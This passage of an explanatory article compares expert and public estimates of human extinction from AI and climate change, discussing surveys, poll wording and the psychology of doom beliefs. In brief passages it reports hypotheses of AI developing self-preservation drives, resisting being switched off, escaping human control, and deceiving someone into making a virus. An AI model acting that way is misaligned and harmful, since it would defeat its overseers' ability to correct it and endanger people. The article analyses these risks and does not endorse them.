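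Field's results suggest that experts disagree about this reply. He asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics and AI safety researchers gave fairly similar ratings to the claim that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, averaging 3.35 and 3.71. On whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers only 1.29. Academics were also much more inclined to think that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about.

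Field found that the least concerned people were also the least familiar with the theory. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He suggests that clearer explanations might change minds, but his survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

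Other experts doubt that an AI system could carry out the physical steps needed to cause extinction. In one common scenario, an AI system designs a virus and tricks someone into making it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that this was easy to imagine, because people already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a pathogen requires many delicate steps in the right order, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that predictions of extinction are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. If she is right, confident reassurances can't be tested either, although the people making an extraordinary claim arguably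 owe more evidence.

The figures also depend on who counts as an expert, and no group of experts is neutral, because anyone who knows a lot about AI had some reason to learn about it. People who believe that AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of safety specialists will partly reflect who chooses to enter the field. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

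Some of the disagreement also arises because experts were asked about different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome could count as catastrophic while falling far short of extinction, because the threshold was more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in costs. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a large enough financial loss would qualify without any deaths.

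### Warnings from inside the AI companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, according to International Business Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was giving his personal view, not the company's estimate, and he considered the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

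Others gave higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a timeframe, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, gave no number but warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

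These figures can't be averaged because Hubinger's covers the next ten years, Irving's has no deadline, and Williams's depends on a condition that he may or may not expect to hold. Small changes in retelling also matter. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and applies it to "this decade", but Hubinger spoke for himself and about the next ten years. The shorter period makes the same 10% risk much more alarming, since only four years of this decade remain.

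People who work at AI companies are worth hearing from because they may see new systems and their failures before outsiders do, but those who speak publicly are not a random sample of staff. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had approached people through its own contacts and that safety teams were over-represented. One of the twelve, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number.

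Researchers outside the companies are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it.

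### Climate change and AI side by side

| Question | Date | Group | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a cause of extinction by 2100 | 2022 | Good Judgment's superforecasters | 1% combined; most answers far lower |
| Climate change is a cause of extinction by 2300 | 2022 | Good Judgment's superforecasters | 3% combined; most answers far lower |
| Climate change causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 2020 | Toby Ord | 0.1% |
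| AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 2020 | Toby Ord | 10% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2022 | Tournament's AI specialists | 3% (median) |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2022 | Tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% (median) |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
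| AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | Spring 2026 | Forecasting panel's AI experts | 5% (median) |
| AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | Spring 2026 | Forecasting panel's superforecasters | 2.4% (median) |

Ord's two estimates are the easiest to compare because he used the same definition and period for both. He thought AI was a hundred times more dangerous than climate change. The superforecasters' estimates are harder to compare because their 1% for climate change is a combined forecast, while their 0.38% for AI is a median. But typical answers suggest that AI is far riskier.

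The AI figures are higher than the climate figures and much more spread out in percentage terms. Few people have made a serious estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change by 2100, and nearly all of them would disagree with a figure of 50%. Many more specialists have given a figure for AI. An estimate of 50% is well above the median in every large survey, but some people who have built these systems would agree with it, while others would call it absurd. Any single "expert estimate" for AI therefore depends on which group was asked and which question they answered, and a different choice can change the figure more than tenfold.

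## What does the public believe, and how much do the survey answers mean?

The public names climate change as a likely cause of human extinction more often than AI, but specialists consider AI the more likely cause. In September 2026, most Americans also said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. It is much harder to tell how probable people think extinction is, because their answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In one survey, a change to the question moved the typical answer by a factor of 750,000.

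### Surveys that ask about both risks

In the summer of 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to name, in their own words, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, weighted the sample to match the population and estimated that the most common answers among British adults would be climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), and pandemics (37%). They estimated that 9% would name AI.

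Climate change comes first partly because the researchers counted "war" separately from nuclear weapons. If the two are combined, 75% of people named war or weapons of some kind, while 65% named climate change or another environmental problem such as pollution. Far fewer people named AI, whichever grouping is used.

The polling company YouGov has instead let Britons choose up to three causes from a list. In its *There has been a 10pt increase...* (2023), 38% chose climate change and 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". People chose AI from the list nearly twice as often as they named it in the open question a year later, and chose climate change much less often. Elsey and Moss think climate change's figure may be lower because most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two causes, whereas nearly all of theirs named three. Picking fewer causes would lower every figure on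 the list, which makes the higher figure for AI more striking. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or think of it but worry about looking silly.

In the United States, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023 how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. In this survey, people could express concern about as many causes as they liked, and concern about AI was much closer to concern about climate change.

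| Cause | Britain 2024, named without a list | Britain 2023, chosen from a list | US 2023, very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 66% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 52% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 53% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% | 37% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 46% |

Respondents in all three surveys ranked climate change above AI. Specialists who have compared the two risks rank AI higher, and Toby Ord thought it a hundred times more dangerous. This difference in ranking is better evidence than any single percentage in the table, because each survey asked the same people about both risks in the same way. But the gap among Americans was only six points, and all three surveys were done before the warnings about AI that filled the news in September 2026. AI has quite possibly overtaken climate change among Americans since then.

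Answers to these questions can change quickly with the news. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war and 42% chose climate change, according to YouGov. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% chose nuclear war, while climate change stayed at 41%. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a public statement by leading researchers about the risk of extinction. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, by the anti-nuclear campaigner Shawcroft, reports that about two thirds of Britons chose nuclear war by January 2025.

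Because respondents could give at most three answers, naming one cause also left them fewer answers for the others. Elsey and Moss were surprised to find that people who had voted for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. These voters may fear AI more, but they were also much less likely to name climate change, which left them an answer to use for another cause.

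Most importantly, people can name a cause of extinction without expecting extinction. YouGov (2022) asked which causes, "if any", were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion can still answer "climate change". When YouGov asked Britons in January 2022 when humans would go extinct, 15% said within the next 500 years, 23% said never and 27% didn't know. In 2023 only about one in ten thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, no more than the year before, even though the share choosing AI as a likely cause had more than doubled. So people seem to have changed their minds about the likely cause of extinction, but not about whether it will happen in their lifetime.

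### American opinion on AI

Before the autumn of 2026, American concern about extinction from AI had no clear trend. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so part of the rise since March could be chance.

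After several researchers at leading AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, pollsters soon asked the public about it. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines reported the total, 63%. When respondents were grouped by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, 17% on both the left and the right chose "almost certainly". However, 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right.

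The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has an accurate headline, but many readers will take it to mean that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Only 37% of the sample chose one of the two strongest answers. The largest group within the 63% chose "moderate", which is vague. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that risk moderate, or significant given what is at stake.

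CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from the same week. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Harm is a much broader category than extinction, since it includes even a single death.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. YouGov's figure the year before was 43%, but the difference doesn't show that concern grew, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which can worry people even if they think extinction is unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked which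 danger concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

It is unclear how much of this alarm will last. The jump in fear of nuclear war in 2022 shows how quickly opinion can move after bad news. But Americans' dislike of AI isn't just a reaction to the September warnings. 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and that share had hardly changed since March.

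The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, followed with a poll in October. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. The article gives no figure for extinction.

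In YouGov's 2023 survey, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion, but not about nuclear weapons or world war. Part of the reason is that three in ten adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end in the next decade, more than twice the share among the oldest group. But the age gap in concern was wider than the gap in expected likelihood, so young people's higher estimates probably don't explain all of their worry.

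### Estimates in percentages

Few surveys ask people to put a number on the chance of human extinction. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports that the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction from AI alone by 2100 and got a median of about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

The median answer can be 15% even when the most common answer is 1%. If nine people answer 1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90%, the middle answer is 15%, but more people say 1% than any other figure. A journalist could fairly report that the typical American sees a 15% chance of extinction from AI, or that the most common view is that it almost certainly won't happen. Because opinion is so spread out, neither figure describes the public well on its own.

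A person also couldn't consistently hold both estimates, 5% for extinction from all causes and 15% for extinction from AI, because the first includes the second. The two surveys had different samples and wording, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But YouGov found a similar inconsistency within a single survey in 2023. Before mentioning any causes, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, 46% were concerned about extinction from AI and 66% about extinction from nuclear weapons, even though anyone concerned about either should also be concerned about extinction in general.

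YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a specific event is more likely than a broader one that includes it. "The end of the human race" is abstract, whereas a nuclear war is easy to picture. People will therefore tend to express more alarm in surveys that name a cause, and almost every poll on AI and extinction names one.

Some people answer 50% when they mean they have no idea. Many people may do this on a question as unfamiliar as human extinction, and each of their answers raises the average as much as one from somebody who really believes the odds are even.

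### The same question in percentages and in odds

People's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers surveyed 912 university graduates alongside specialists and superforecasters. When the organisers asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. When they showed examples of rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the medians were 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million.

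The answers are easier to compare as odds. A 5% chance is 1 in 20, which is 750,000 times as likely as 1 in 15 million. A 2% chance is 1 in 50, which is 600,000 times as likely as 1 in 30 million.

| Event | Asked as a percentage | Asked as "1 in X" | How many times higher in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

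By comparison, the AI specialists and superforecasters in the tournament spent months arguing over a gap that was only about eightfold at the end.

A likely explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have just seen or one that comes easily to mind. Anchoring could distort the answers in both directions. On a percentage scale, most people think in whole numbers, and 1% feels like the smallest answer short of "impossible". Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may therefore write 1%, or 2% to be on the safe side. To express 1 chance in 10,000, they would have to write 0.01%, which few people would think to do.

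The odds question pushes people the other way, toward lower estimates. Someone who has just read that a freak accident has a one-in-a-million chance might pick a much larger number for human extinction, because it sounds much rarer. People can also overshoot easily, since typing three more zeros makes the estimate a thousand times smaller. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

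Neither set of answers is very reliable, but the low one is especially hard to defend. In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about 1 in a million. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from all causes combined at 1 in 15 million would have to believe that asteroids are far less dangerous than Ord estimates, and that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI add almost no risk. Some of the graduates may believe this, but it seems more likely that they had no settled number in mind and were influenced by the examples.

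The 5% answer looks more sensible because experts give similar figures. The tournament's specialists gave a median of 6% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. But people also tend to write down 5% for anything that seems unlikely but possible, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

The graduates' median estimate for AI was two fifths of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages and half of it when they answered in odds, so the ratio was similar in both formats. People may have a rough idea of how dangerous AI is relative to other threats but hardly any idea of how large the total risk is. This is another reason to trust their rankings of risks more than the probabilities they give.

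The same effect may influence experts' answers. Specialists and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so a few examples presumably would not change their estimates by a factor of 600,000. But wording clearly affected the AI researchers who gave dates 56 years apart for two nearly identical achievements.

### Answers in words

Most polls offer phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, which makes them easier to answer but harder to interpret. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 25% of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% said the same of AI. Very few people can be planning for an alien invasion, so it seems that a sizeable minority will call almost any threat "somewhat likely" when a pollster suggests it. Some of the 44% probably answered the AI question in the same way.

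Questions about concern are also ambiguous. "How concerned are you that AI will end the human race?" could mean "How much do you worry about this?" or "How bad would it be?" Someone who never thinks about AI might answer "very concerned" because human extinction would be terrible, so pollsters can't tell from the answers how much people worry.

Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. In 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% said so for the next thousand years. Many polls on AI give no time frame, so some respondents may be thinking of their children's lifetimes and others of the year 3000.

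Pollsters also describe the outcome differently. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov and Yahoo that AI was somewhat or very likely to "destroy humanity", according to Android Central. In a survey the following summer, only 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Fear of AI is unlikely to have halved in the months between. Some people may think AI could destroy humanity without killing everyone, by ruining what makes life worth living. Registered voters are also a narrower group than all adults, and the answer options may have differed.

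The same vagueness affects the often-quoted finding that 56% of young people in ten countries agreed that humanity is doomed, since "doomed" specifies neither an outcome nor a date.

Some changes in wording matter less. YouGov's first American poll on the subject, also in April 2023, found that 46% of more than 20,000 adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. They had just answered a question that mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After some criticism, YouGov ran the smaller survey of nine causes, which dropped that introduction, began with extinction in general and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned. So this figure didn't depend on an alarming introduction, and polls on AI have some value. Pollsters get very different results mainly when they change what people are estimating or the scale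 on which they answer.

Even the name of the threat can affect survey answers. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but in 2023, 66% had been concerned about nuclear weapons, which are a technology. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but many people who worry about nuclear weapons probably don't think of them when they hear the word "technology".

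### High estimates and little everyday worry

AI does not dominate voters' politics, though one might expect it to if more than a quarter of them really believed it would end humanity. The survey that Jain describes, which the magazine The Argument ran among 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, also asked people for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, and a quarter of all voters said that extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two.

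These figures imply that more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely had at least two issues they considered more important. They also imply that most of the 6% who did name AI didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

A person may care a great deal about AI and still rank the cost of living and health care above it, so the title of Jain's article goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". But for many people, the belief seems to have little influence on what they want from politicians. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives.

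British answers are similar. In 2023 YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as its effects on work and society.

Other explanations are possible. Some people may say "likely" in a survey without having thought about the question before and then forget it. Others may sincerely believe it but see no point in treating it as a political issue because they think nobody can do anything. In the Los Angeles Times report on the October poll, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the film "The Terminator" but was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

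His remark could be fatalism or low self-efficacy, since he may think governments could control AI even if he can't. The polls don't show which view is more common, because pollsters rarely ask whether the outcome depends on what anyone does. In Politico's survey, 48% of people wanted to pause AI development, which is some indirect evidence against widespread fatalism, since a pause would make little sense to someone who thought the outcome was fixed. But none of these surveys measures perceived control directly, so nobody knows how many of the 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are also fatalists.

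### How far is the public from the experts?

For AI, the answer depends on which public estimate one uses. The tournament's forecasts are the best comparison because, like the public estimates, they concern literal extinction by 2100. The median forecast was 3% among its AI specialists and 0.38% among its superforecasters.

| Public estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Compared with AI specialists (3%) | Compared with superforecasters (0.38%) |
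|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' American median, about 15% | 5 times higher | about 40 times higher |
| Graduates asked for a percentage, 2% | a third lower | about 5 times higher |
| Graduates asked for odds, 1 in 30 million | 900,000 times lower | about 110,000 times lower |

Rethink Priorities' figure supports the common claim that the public sees far more risk than experts do. The graduates' 2% puts the public between the two groups of experts. The graduates' answer in odds is probably a poor measure of what they believe, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other two figures.

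AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 10%, which is closer to the public's 15%. But their estimate covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, so the true gap is probably wider than five percentage points.

The public and the researchers may differ more in how many people are nearly certain. In Politico's survey, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Among the researchers, the mean answer was 18.3%, half answered 10% or more, and apparently a quarter answered 25% or more. Given those figures, at most about 15% of the researchers could have answered 90% or higher. The real share is probably much smaller, because that limit assumes everyone else gave the lowest answers that fit. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. If "likely" means more than 50%, at most a quarter of the researchers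 agreed, and probably far fewer.

Nobody can calculate the gap between public and expert views on climate change from these surveys, because the 58% of Britons who named it and the 52% of Americans who were concerned about it are shares of people, while the expert figures are probabilities. The expert figures also vary widely. If a survey found that the median person saw a 5% chance of extinction from climate change by 2100, that would be five times the superforecasters' combined forecast of 1%, but about 9,000 times the typical superforecaster's answer of 0.00055%. The public would be well above the experts in both cases, but until someone asks the public for a probability, the firmest evidence of a difference is that people rank climate change above AI and specialists don't.

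## Why do some people expect extinction with more confidence than experts do?

Researchers don't seem to have tracked people as they moved from ordinary worry to the conviction that humanity is finished, so every explanation of doom beliefs rests on indirect evidence. Some explanations concern what people hear, others concern temperament, trust or mood, and several could apply to the same person. They don't fit climate change and AI equally well, mainly because many experts also think the risk of extinction from AI is high, while hardly any think so about climate change.

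### How a catastrophe becomes the end of humanity

Most climate warnings are about something less than extinction, but they can change as people repeat them. A deadline such as 2030 usually starts as a statement that emissions have to fall by a certain amount before that year to keep warming under a target. Someone repeats it without the target, and it becomes a claim that people have until 2030 to save the world. The next listener hears that it will be too late after 2030, and may naturally assume this means too late for humanity to survive, although the original statement wasn't about survival.

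People can also misread claims about tipping points. An ice sheet may pass a threshold beyond which nobody can stop its loss, even though the melting takes many centuries. It is then fair to call the loss irreversible, but people could still cut emissions and move away from the coasts. Readers can easily miss this and apply "irreversible" to the whole climate, and then to the fate of civilisation.

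Forecasts of billions of deaths are probably the easiest to confuse with forecasts of extinction, because nobody can picture numbers that large. If four billion people died, about half of humanity would still be alive. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the two outcomes separately, and the medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute show roughly how much the confusion could matter.

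| Forecast for 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction | How many times likelier than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, any cause | 20% | 6% | about 3 |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Specialists, AI | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 6 |

Superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%. Someone who mistook the first figure for the second would overstate the forecast of extinction ninefold, but would still think extinction was only 9% likely. This confusion can't by itself explain why some people are nearly certain of extinction.

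Some people expect extinction because they believe a speaker who tells them about it directly. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie describes a spokesperson for the protest group Extinction Rebellion asking schoolchildren, "What are you going to do if you grow up?" A child who came away expecting to die young would have understood the spokesperson correctly. Ritchie also criticises one of the group's founders for telling young people to give up hope.

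Fatalism about AI sometimes starts from a fear of becoming useless. *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, an interview study, quotes a student who complained that people were losing their skills and relying on ChatGPT for everything, and who ended with "Maybe this is the end actually, the end for humanity." Another said "We are doomed" and wondered what to do with a life in which AI does everything better. Neither described anything that would kill people. These are only a few interviews, but they fit the polls in which far more Americans thought AI would "destroy humanity" than thought it would cause human extinction.

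There is therefore fairly good evidence that people use the language of extinction for lesser disasters. It is less clear how many of them go on to expect everyone to die. Ritchie has the same doubt about the survey in which 56% of young people agreed that humanity is doomed. The question was whether climate change made them think various things, all of them negative, and she suspects that some answered quickly or felt led. But she also gets a stream of messages from frightened young people, and thinks that many do mean it. (She had wondered whether she was living in an echo chamber, but the survey persuaded her that such anxiety is widespread.)

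### Vivid and repeated coverage

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can remember a human extinction, but films, headlines and detailed scenarios may make one easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

In *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels*, Figueroa-Barra, Guerrero-Mardones and colleagues (2025) sorted 120 Spanish-language news articles and social media posts from late 2023 and early 2024. They classed 29% as catastrophic thinking or fatalism, though this figure may not show how common such material is. They classed another 41% as activism, 25% as ways of coping and 6% as grief for lost places. Of the people producing the material, 40% were ordinary citizens and 15% were scientists.

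The 29% figure for fatalism describes a narrow sample, not climate coverage in Spanish as a whole. The researchers only collected items that mentioned eco-anxiety or solastalgia (distress at damage to a familiar place) in connection with people's feelings, then used software to select those with many emotional and anxious words. This excluded ordinary reports about emissions or solar power. The fatalism category also combines expecting the worst with thinking that one's own efforts make little difference. In addition, the article gives two different lists of its four coding categories, and the team didn't calculate how often the coders agreed.

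Alarming language is a poor guide to how pessimistic an article is, because the article may also explain how to fix the problem. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a study of news about AI, measured optimism and pessimism separately from general sentiment because ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture them.

Figueroa-Barra and colleagues studied what people published, not how it affected readers. Polls and events provide some evidence of effects. Fear of nuclear war jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine, and people new to the subject gave higher estimates of AI risk after a single public discussion at Harvard. But as more Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction, the share expecting extinction in their lifetime did not rise. Coverage seems to influence which danger people think of, but the evidence that it makes them confident of extinction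 is much weaker.

### A general outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. These dangers are very different, so part of each estimate may come from the forecaster's general view of how fragile the world is.

The same correlation could have other causes. The dangers aren't fully independent, since AI might help someone make a biological weapon. A forecaster who expects institutions to fail also has a reason to raise every estimate, and some people may just write larger numbers than others. Social circles could matter too. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where people often discuss all of these risks together. One reader of the results guessed that the worried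 participants were more neurotic and more open to unusual ideas, but the participants hadn't taken a personality test.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. General pessimism ought to affect both, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. A more charitable reading is that someone who expects only very powerful AI to be dangerous has no reason to predict anything unusual for the next few years.

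The same participants overestimated how much risk others saw in AI. If they thought their view was more common than it was, they had less reason to question it. Across the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. This doesn't prove that the lower estimates were right, since a person can accurately predict other people's answers even when those answers are wrong.

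*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, is the closest thing to a study of which members of the general public hold doom beliefs about AI. They found that people viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably if they were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to anxiety and other negative emotions), and more favourably if they were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology. Most participants rejected the extreme statements about AI.

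*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that recruited 402 Americans online in June 2023. Half of them talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Despite the article's title, they did not estimate the probability of doom. The personality results also concern AI's effects in general, and a lonely person could dislike what chatbots are doing to society without expecting them to kill anyone. The survey also can't show whether loneliness came before these attitudes.

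*Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found a similar link with neuroticism among students in Saudi Arabia, although it too measured general attitudes. Neuroticism has now been linked to a negative view of AI in two quite different groups, but a link with the expected probability of extinction is still a guess.

Views of technology may matter as much as personality. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compared countries, found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted people's views of AI better than any other survey answer. The link was strong in most settings but not all. Even before learning anything about AI, someone who thinks technology has mostly made life better will probably hear a warning about AI differently from someone who thinks it has mostly made life worse.

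Technical education doesn't seem to produce agreement about AI risk. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) collected p(doom) estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 664 engineering students. The students split sharply into a low group and a high group, which differed in socioeconomic status but not significantly in gender or department. The survey defined p(doom) as the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI, so some high estimates may have been about lost jobs.

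People are also gloomier about the world than about their own lives. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay on the EA Forum, uses the psychologist Tali Sharot's research on this gap to explain why so many intelligent people fear AI. The same pattern appears in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, where 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. But their top concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. If they had been thinking of extinction, they would have had little reason to be less worried for themselves, because it would kill them too.

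### Distrust of governments and companies

The danger from climate change or AI depends on what governments and companies do about it, so people who distrust them have a reason to give higher estimates. Amina from the first section, for example, thinks the chance of extinction is 70% if governments carry on as they are and 20% if they cut emissions fast. Her overall estimate should be 65% if she distrusts governments and sees a 90% chance that they will carry on, but only 25% if she trusts them and puts that chance at 10%. This difference of 40 percentage points comes entirely from how much she trusts governments, since her beliefs about the climate are the same in both cases.

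Some evidence suggests that trust influences how people see AI. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of Americans, found that concern about AI varied with general trust in science, experience of using chatbots, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research on self-driving cars in which people's sense of risk depended strongly on their trust in the technology and in the institutions that regulate it. But trust in science, trust in regulators and trust in companies are different, and none of this research concerns the probability of extinction.

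Distrust can also make people less worried. A person who distrusts climate scientists may think the problem is exaggerated, while one who distrusts oil companies and politicians may think it is hopeless. AI companies give people two reasons for suspicion, because they build the technology and also warn about it. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this "doom trolling", according to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*. He accuses companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI of solemnly describing the harms their models will cause while acting as if they cannot prevent them. Some people will decide that the warnings are marketing, while others will believe them and may come to feel helpless as well as afraid.

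Distrust is a good explanation in principle, because it would raise even a perfectly rational person's estimate. But it still needs testing. Researchers would have to ask the same people whom they trust, how likely they think extinction is, and how much their estimate would change if the people in charge behaved well.

### Low mood

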